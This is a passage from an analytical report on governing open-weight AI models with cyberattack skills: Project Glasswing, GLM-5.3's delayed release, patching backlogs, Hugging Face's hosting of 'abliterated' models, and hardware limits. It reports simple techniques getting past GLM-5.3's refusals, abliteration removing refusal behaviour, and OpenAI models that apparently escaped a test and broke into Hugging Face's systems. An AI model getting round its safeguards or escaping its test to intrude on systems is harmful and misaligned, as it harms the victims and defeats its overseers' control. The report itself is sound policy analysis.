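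A report about an open model may be most useful to whoever can repair what the model attacks. If testers find that an open model can break into a common type of router, the router's manufacturer can fix it, and the fix works against every copy of the model and against human attackers. The DNA researchers who privately warned the makers of screening software about redesigned proteins took this approach. De Gregorio similarly recommends that governments and companies share what they learn about attacks that use AI.

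The usual deadline still makes sense in such cases, but it should depend on how long the router's manufacturer needs to fix the flaw, not on how long the model's developer needs. The finding is also harder to keep secret, because anyone can download the model and run the same test. Some attacks target people, and no patch can protect a pensioner from a convincing phone call, although banks can delay unusual transfers.

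The best time to report a flaw is before the weights are out, because a report can achieve much less afterward. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with outsiders first using the model on the developer's computers while the developer watches for unexpected problems. A report can then still lead to a real repair, or to a decision not to publish the weights.

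## A head start for defenders: Project Glasswing and GLM-5.3

Coordinated disclosure gives a software company some weeks to repair a flaw before the flaw becomes public. In 2026 two AI companies applied the same idea to models that could find thousands of flaws. Anthropic let only selected defenders use its model for months. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, held back the weights of a comparable model for about two weeks and then published them. How much either delay achieved depends on what people repaired in the meantime.

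### Who got Mythos Preview first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

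Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models before long and doubted that all of them would be careful, so it didn't put Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them were to scan their own products and the free software that everybody relies on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations on condition that they met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

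### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company built it by training the base model of its earlier GLM-5.2 for longer and on more varied tasks. Z.ai said it would release the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected partners access first and reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

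Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay a release before. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

The weights were due around 28 August, and they were out by 17 September, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of the model. That makes it possible to count the head start in days:

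| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Glasswing began |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | First partners get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join | 56 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About 28 August | Weights due | 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 163 |

The first partners had about 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and the organisations that joined in June had 87. Everyone else had two weeks' notice that such a model was coming.

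By ordinary disclosure standards, 143 days is generous. For a flaw reported on the first day, it covers Project Zero's 90-day deadline and the 30 days for installing the patch, with about three weeks to spare. But Glasswing's partners didn't find every flaw on the first day, and any they reported after 30 May had fewer than 90 days left.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long defenders can expect such a window to last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test:

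- The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones that a technically minded novice could do to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.
- The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

For each open model, AISI then found an earlier closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown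 a gap of six to ten months.

The network result is the weaker evidence, because AISI has fewer such simulations and a model may stall in one because it cannot sustain a long task, not because it lacks hacking skill. The simulations also had no active defenders. However, AISI may slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Glasswing's 143 days, a little under five months, fall within AISI's range. But AISI's figures predate GLM-5.3, and AISI warned that they couldn't show whether open models would match the big jump that closed models had made in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published later by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that GLM-5.3 hadn't quite matched it. The paper puts GLM-5.3, which launched in August, where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier,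 in January or February, before Mythos Preview. If Barry is right, the first partners still had some of their lead left when GLM-5.3 came out.

### What tests of GLM-5.3 found

Z.ai published its own comparison with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also restricts to vetted organisations:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
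| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. That is a fairly good combination for a public model, because defenders mostly need the first skill and attackers need both. The trend is less comforting, because GLM-5.3 more than doubled the 24.4% that GLM-5.2 had scored on ExploitBench two months earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had rewarded the model in training for finding flaws, but that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had aimed for.

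Z.ai's scores look trustworthy, because it reported 32.2% on ExploitBench for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and CAISI independently got 32%. In its September assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026.

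Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious people can do, but also helps defenders.

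Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the kind of closed model that comes out well in this comparison, but an outside test supports the same conclusion. The security company Irregular asked the released version of GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

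The refusals matter less than Anthropic's emphasis suggests, though, because users can train them out of a downloaded copy. Two weeks spent strengthening them could have had little effect except on Z.ai's own servers and on the most casual users.

Irregular also found a reason for caution about all such scores. It tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in well-known open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the original. Memorisation helps less with a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation doesn't explain why one model beats another.

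### How many flaws people repaired

Glasswing's first results in finding flaws were impressive. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and other important software. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 flaws by the model's estimate, 6,202 of them serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as serious.

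Repairs went much more slowly. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The security company VulnCheck has followed the programme since it began. Its researcher Patrick Garrity compared Anthropic's claims with the public ledger in which the company records the open-source flaws it has disclosed. The figures below, for flaws of every severity, come from Anthropic's May report, from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

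| | 22 May | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the models reported | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed as a share of all | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The September column matters most because it falls within days of when GLM-5.3's weights were due. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of the flaws on its list, and maintainers had fixed fewer than a tenth of the ones they knew about.

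Garrity has other complaints. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. By November the ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. The maintainers of curl, which a vast number of other programs use to transfer files, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through Anthropic's newer scanning service.

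In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic published totals without details and expected people to trust them. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and restricting Mythos gave defenders less time than it seems. AISI's tests suggest otherwise, since it counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded.

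Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's November figures against Anthropic's own and concluded that only part of the criticism holds up. The ledger covers the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reported, so it leaves out any that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and patches quietly. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses that used a weaker Anthropic model to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

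The ledger may also undercount open-source repairs. In September Anthropic's summary page listed 421 flaws as patched, twice as many as the ledger. Anthropic had said in May that it probably missed some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it. Dividing by the number of candidate flaws is also a little unfair, since Anthropic doesn't report most candidates until a person has checked them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts the number of candidates in October at more than 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

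Even the generous count leaves a large backlog. If maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September, up from 97 in late May, they were patching about 22 a week. Nearly 2,100 of the flaws reported to them were still marked as open. At that rate, they would need more than a year and a half to clear the backlog, even if no new flaws were reported.

It would help if models could also write the patches. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tests two leading models on six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The sample is small and difficult, but the result suggests that the number of skilled people available will continue to limit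 the pace of patching for now.

### The defenders who needed an open model

The case for restricting a model assumes that defenders can use it when they need to, but in July 2026 Hugging Face couldn't. An AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal data and passwords. The agent later turned out to be a set of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

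Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, also from DeepLearning.AI, identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log left the company.

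David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took this as proof that limits on American models are self-defeating (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, however, wrote that the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. That seems right, but the advice only works if somebody publishes capable models. A permanent ban on open models with hacking skills would have left Hugging Face's investigators worse off, but a delay of a few months wouldn't have, because GLM-5.2 was far from the strongest model of its day.

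Companies can also make exceptions for people they trust. Anthropic already had a programme that relaxed the filters for approved security professionals, and in October it divided the programme into three levels of access. But a company that hasn't applied before an attack is unlikely to want to apply during one.

### Whether attackers have used the lead

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued against alarm soon after Glasswing began. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that people had predicted disaster from open models after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the fear passed both times. He guessed that running a model on the scale of Mythos would take about 100 top-end chips at $10,000 a day, which few attackers could afford. He also thought it unhealthy for one private company to decide how secure everyone's software should be.

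The argument about cost now looks weak. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos, and AISI estimated that one long run of AISI's simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46. Lambert's scepticism about the damage has held up better. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that far more flaws had been recorded than the year before, but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knows of attacks on two of them.

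Investigators don't seem to have publicly tied any serious attack to GLM-5.3 since its release. This is only mildly reassuring. Hugging Face had a complete log of the attack on it and still couldn't tell, when it published its account, whether the intruder ran on a hosted model or an open one. A criminal gang that ran GLM-5.3 on its own machines would leave even less evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and that may still happen.

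### What a useful delay would need

Z.ai gave its partners a two-week head start, about as long as a maintainer takes to patch one serious flaw. That was enough time to test the model and its safeguards, but not to repair much of what the model found. Z.ai reports that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and the developers of the affected software are very unlikely to have fixed most of them in two weeks.

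Instead of setting a fixed release date, a developer might do better to hold the weights until people had patched most of the worst flaws the model had found, with a limit of perhaps six months so that one neglected project couldn't block the release forever. But no developer controls when the others publish. Glasswing's lead depended on how soon somebody else published a similar model, and if a company waits six months, a competitor may publish in three.

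Who gets early access also matters, because security firms can find flaws quickly but usually someone else has to fix them. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and several Chinese security firms among those who tested the model with Z.ai. Glasswing included more of the companies that can fix flaws, since Apple, Google and Microsoft can both repair their products and send the repairs to users. It worked less well for open-source software, where volunteers received reports from a company whose model they mostly couldn't use themselves. Z.ai argued, fairly, that smaller teams and open-source developers should have these tools too, and both companies have since offered to scan open-source projects for free.

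Neither company's partners had to share their findings with the other's, so the two groups may have reported the same flaws to the same tired volunteers. A neutral coordinator could merge the reports, much as CERT/CC does for single flaws. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be best suited to run the work in the long term.

Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it, and a capable model can use the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw faster than a person can. Once such a model is public, the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches may be too long. Anthropic advises network operators to test and install patches faster, and to rely more on measures that don't depend on a particular patch, such as a second login step. A commentary in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and argues that governments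 should put their effort into securing public and private systems.

A delay can still make checking and patching easier if funding goes to that work. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million for use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, although it reported in May that checking and patching were the bottleneck. A similar programme could pay for more maintainers.

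## Model libraries: removing a file that others have copied

After Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, other people altered them and uploaded the results to Hugging Face. Some advertised their versions for hacking. Hugging Face removed at least one of these in early October 2026 and left similar ones up. Removing a file does less when people can easily find or make another copy.

### How much passes through Hugging Face

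Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew to 13 million users in 2025. By September 2026, more than 18 million people were using the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Each model has a page with its files, a description and tags. Visitors can sort models by likes or by downloads over the past 30 days, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) explains, so already popular models are the easiest to find.

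Most downloads go to a tiny share of the models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The 200 most-downloaded models of each week came to 2,875 different models, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the site, but accounted for 49.6% of the downloads. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026) summarises Hugging Face's own figures for January to August 2026, in which 1.5% of 2.96 million models received 99.2% of all downloads. A library that checked only those models, about 44,000, would miss fewer than one download in a hundred.

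Popularity is a poor guide to danger, though. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that in a July 2026 count, the most-downloaded model, a small one that programs use to compare the meanings of sentences, had 255 million downloads. Longpre and colleagues point out that outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. A model that helps people break into computers could do a lot of harm with 50 downloads, and about 86% of the models on the site have had fewer than 200.

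Many people also get a model from someone who has compressed or repackaged it, not from its developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. If a few accounts like this declined to repackage a model, fewer people could run it at home, but nothing obliges them to decline.

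### Rules, reports and gates

Hugging Face's content policy covers models as well as text and images. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, reproduces the clauses on hacking. They forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists the penalties, which range from removing a file to closing an account. Users who disagree can complain to the company or go to an outside body that settles disputes, which is more recourse than the payment firms offered the sites they dropped.

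According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, anyone can report a model by choosing a reason, such as a legal or ethical issue, and describing the problem, which opens a public discussion. Other people can then comment, but reporting a dangerous model may also draw attention to it.

The site also checks files for viruses, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The check protects people who download a model, but it doesn't detect what they could do with it.

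An uploader can also put a model behind an access gate, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes:

1. A visitor logs in and asks for access.
2. The uploader approves requests by hand or lets the site approve them automatically.
3. An approved user can download the files.
4. The uploader can withdraw access later, which stops further downloads but leaves the copies already made.

People who want Meta's Llama models must give their details and accept the licence, and the review can take a few days, according to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions. A gate like this produces a list of who downloaded a model, which could help an investigator later. But the uploader runs the gate, not Hugging Face, and someone Meta approves can upload an altered version without a gate, and often without the licence's restrictions.

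### Nvidia's offer

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the deal still needs regulatory approval.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department's concern is competition, but control of that distribution point would also matter for misuse. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it gains when people download more models. It also depends heavily on governments, which decide where it may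 sell its chips. An owner in that position might remove too few models on its own initiative and too many when a government asked.

### Thousands of models that don't refuse

Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July, roughly one in every 450 on the site, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. All three tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards.

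Abliteration removes a small part of a model's internal workings that largely determines whether it refuses a request. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues identified this part and found that removing it made the model much more willing to answer. The change leaves most of the model's other abilities intact and costs far less than training a new model.

In October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that its developer still had other models on the site, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 with gated access, which the developer says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face didn't answer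 when Transformer asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards on their own, but thought that offering the finished product to everyone was different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replied that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". 何 (2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*) adds that Weidmann thinks most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agreed that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubted that these benefits outweigh the risks.

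Weidmann gives no figures for who uses the models, and download counts don't show this. His critics lack data too, because nobody has shown how many attackers got their model from Hugging Face. The best evidence of danger is about what the models can do. In Anthropic's September tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. But the unaltered model has that skill too, and simple tricks usually get past its refusals, so an abliterated copy mainly saves its user from having to use them.

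### Telling an unrestricted tool from a weapon

Hugging Face's policy depends on what a model is "designed" to do, which is clearer for some models than for others:

| Model | Evidence of a harmful purpose | Legitimate uses |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on that makes sexual pictures of a named actress | Its file name and the actress's likeness | Hardly any |
| GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for writing ransomware | Its description | Testing a client's defences |
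| GLM-5.3 derivative with refusals removed and no stated purpose | The missing refusals | Research, fiction, security work |
| Original GLM-5.3 | Its hacking skill alone | Almost anything |

Hugging Face has been slow to remove even models like the add-on in the table. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models with explicit file names for making pornographic images of female celebrities, all of which violated the site's policy. The problem looks like too little enforcement, since the rule is clear and the file names are easy to search.

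Models for hacking are harder to judge because "offensive security" is also legitimate work, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, faces a similar problem with tools for making fake images. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub considers the whole project, including its marketing and documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. If Hugging Face applied the same test, it would probably remove the derivative that its makers advertise for ransomware and leave the one with no stated purpose.

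An uploader could evade the test by deleting the word "ransomware" and posting the same file again. The test would still do some good, because people who don't know how to alter a model have to find one by its description. It would also be fairer than removing everything tagged "uncensored". Arditi, who says he feels "a bit torn", would like research into ways of customising models without removing nearly all their safeguards. Such methods would give honest users less reason to want the most permissive versions.

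### Recognising a removed file

When a library removes a model, it can at least try to block new uploads of the same files by storing their fingerprints, the short codes also used in model signing, and refusing any upload that matches one. Two different files almost never have the same fingerprint. The check works even if the uploader uses a new account or file name, and it takes very little computation.

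If an uploader changes one weight from 0.0417 to 0.0418, the model will write practically the same answers, but its file's code will no longer match the removed file's. Saving a model as ten files instead of five also produces new codes, so a copy can pass a check for matching codes even when nobody is trying to evade it.

Photo services have a better method for known images of child abuse. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it recognises an image that someone has resized or recoloured. A library could likewise compare the weights themselves and measure how far an upload differs from a removed model. An invented example shows the difficulty:

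| Compared with the removed model | Difference in weights |
|---|---|
| The same model with a few small changes | 0.1% |
| The same model with larger random changes | 0.7% |
| The original, permitted model | 1.0% |
| A harmless Welsh-language derivative | 1.5% |

If the library blocks any file within 0.5% of the banned one, it stops a lightly changed copy but not a heavily changed one. A limit of 0.8% stops both, but the uploader can get around it by making slightly larger changes. A limit of 1.2% also blocks the permitted original, which thousands of honest people use, because removing a model's refusals changes it so little.

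The library could also test how an uploaded model behaves, such as by sending it 100 harmful requests and counting the refusals. This would reveal an abliterated model no matter how somebody had disguised the file. The test takes computing power, so a library might run it only on models that are spreading quickly or resemble a removed one. The library still couldn't tell a criminal's model from a researcher's, since both answer everything.

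### What blocking did to film piracy

Copied films posed the same problem before AI models did. Streaming and torrent sites helped people find copies, and courts ordered internet providers to block those sites. Muffett counts ripped films among his examples of failed control, but research on website blocking has found more mixed results.

The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking in the UK. They compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who hadn't, before and after each round:

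| Year | Sites blocked | Effect on people who had used them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay alone | Moved to other pirate sites or got round the block, with no rise in paid viewing |
| 2013 | 19 sites | Used paid streaming services about 12% more |
| 2014 | 53 sites | Pirated less and used paid services 7% to 12% more |

The 2013 result was strongest among the heaviest users of the blocked sites, whose paid viewing rose by about 24%, compared with 3.5% for the lightest users. This suggests that many regular pirates were not especially determined. They had stuck with one convenient site, and some of them paid when many such sites were blocked at once.

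Results in other countries were less encouraging. When German police closed the popular streaming site kino.to in 2011, piracy fell only briefly and the audience spread across several new sites. A Dutch study of the Pirate Bay block found no lasting effect on downloading.

The comparison with models is imperfect in two ways. People who want new films have to return to a pirate site every week or so and meet the block each time, while getting a model takes only one visit. British pirates also had a good legal alternative, since Netflix offered much the same thing for a modest price. A novelist may accept a milder story when a hosted model won't write the original, but someone who wants ransomware has no lawful service to switch to.

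Removing a model from one library also has the same weakness as the 2012 block. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that people had re-uploaded thousands of the deleted models to Hugging Face. If all 5,000 had been deleted from Civitai, about one in ten resurfaced on Hugging Face. The rest may have become harder to get, but some were probably on smaller sites or private computers.

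Many Chinese developers also publish their models on ModelScope, a library run by Alibaba that doesn't have to follow an American company's decision to remove a file. Torrent indexes for AI models now exist too, and they may keep offering a model after the libraries remove it.

### Encryption that crossed the border anyway

Until the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

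The rules covered software but not printed books. In 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of a new version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

The export controls did have some effect, though. Companies that sold software worldwide had to weaken the versions they shipped abroad, typically to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, so an attacker with enough computers could try them all. A French researcher did so in eight days in 1995. Anyone who cared enough could get PGP, but most people abroad used the browser they had, with its weak keys.

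The controls therefore mostly affected people who had done nothing wrong, and the damage continued after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

A library that removes uncensored models runs a similar risk. Researchers and small security firms tend to follow the rules and would lose a convenient source, while the most capable criminals can remove safeguards themselves. The risk is smaller in one respect, because losing an uncensored model would only inconvenience a novelist, whereas weak encryption endangered everyone who relied on it. The case for removal is strongest for models that few honest people need.

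### Laws against having the file

A library's rules apply only on its own website, but a criminal law can also apply to the copy on someone's computer. The best-known example was in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. It proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the House of Lords.

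British law already banned the images, including realistic ones made by computer. The new offence matters when police find the tool but no pictures. If they search the computer of a man who has been trading in abuse material and find a model trained on it, they don't have to prove that he used the model.

The words "made or adapted" are meant to keep ordinary models out of the offence. A general image generator isn't covered just because someone could misuse it, but a version further trained on abuse images is. Safety testers could also break strict laws by checking whether a model can produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised developers and child-protection groups run those checks.

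Hugging Face has a similar rule for uploads. A clause that seems aimed at Australian users requires them to take steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child abuse or pro-terror material.

A law against possessing a model doesn't help police find copies of it. People can keep a file on a home computer without anyone else knowing, so police will usually come across it while investigating something else. The law's main effects are probably to deter less committed people and to make libraries and their staff more careful.

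It would be hard to write the same law for hacking models. The UK has a similar law for ordinary hacking tools. Since 2008 its Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. This worried security professionals, who routinely share such tools. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the maker designed the tool purely for crime and whether many people use it legitimately. Having a tool is a crime only if the person intends to commit or assist an offence. A law against hacking models would need at least as much care, since the same file can be used for both crime and legitimate security work.

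### How much a removal prevents

Removing a model stops some future downloads, so removal is more useful the sooner it happens. Suppose, as an invented example, that people download a new model 1,000 times in its first week and half as often each week after that. If the model stays up, total downloads approach 2,000.

| Removed after | Downloads already made | Downloads prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
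| 2 weeks | 1,500 | 500 |
| 4 weeks | 1,875 | 125 |

Some of the people turned away will find the model elsewhere, so even the last column overstates the effect of removal. The GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face removed in early October could have been available for five or six weeks, because the original weights were due at the end of August.

A library can also take milder measures sooner and with less evidence. It could leave a doubtful model out of its search results and rankings, so that only people with a direct link would find it. It could also require a verified identity to download uncensored models, instead of letting the uploader control access. Researchers would still get their files, perhaps a day later, and investigators would have a list of downloaders to start from if one of the models were used in an attack.

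None of these measures takes back copies that people have already downloaded, but models go out of date. The jump in hacking skill from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 took only two months. An attacker can keep using last year's model, but has to find a new uncensored copy after every release to have the latest one. If the large libraries removed such copies promptly each time, people who couldn't make their own would be left with older models.

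## Running a model: cloud hosts, chips and export rules

Anyone who downloads a model still needs a computer to run it, and the largest models need far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who use these models rent machines or pay a company that has its own, and these suppliers can turn customers away. Governments can pressure the suppliers or the companies that sell them chips, and the United States tried both in 2026.

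### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. The space they take up depends on how many weights there are and how many bits (ones and zeros) store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits. Users can round them to eight or four bits, which saves memory but makes the model a little less accurate. Here is the calculation for a current large model and a very small one:

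| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |

The large model would realistically run at eight bits per weight. CAISI tested the eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 GB of memory, so GLM-5.3's weights alone would fill more than five H200s. An operator would normally use a server with eight, which leaves about 375 GB for the text the model is working on. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, or tens of dollars an hour to rent.

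The small model fits on a phone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a test in which the model generated roughly ten tokens a second on an ordinary processor, with no AI chip. Mid-sized models such as gpt-oss-20b, which takes up 13 gigabytes, fit on a good gaming graphics card. A user can also keep part of a large model in ordinary memory or on a disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

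AI capabilities soon become available on smaller hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. If hacking ability follows at the same pace, which nobody has shown, a model as capable as Mythos Preview could run on a gaming card by about April 2027. That date may be too early, because the estimate rests on benchmark scores, and small models tend to do worse on long tasks than their scores suggest.

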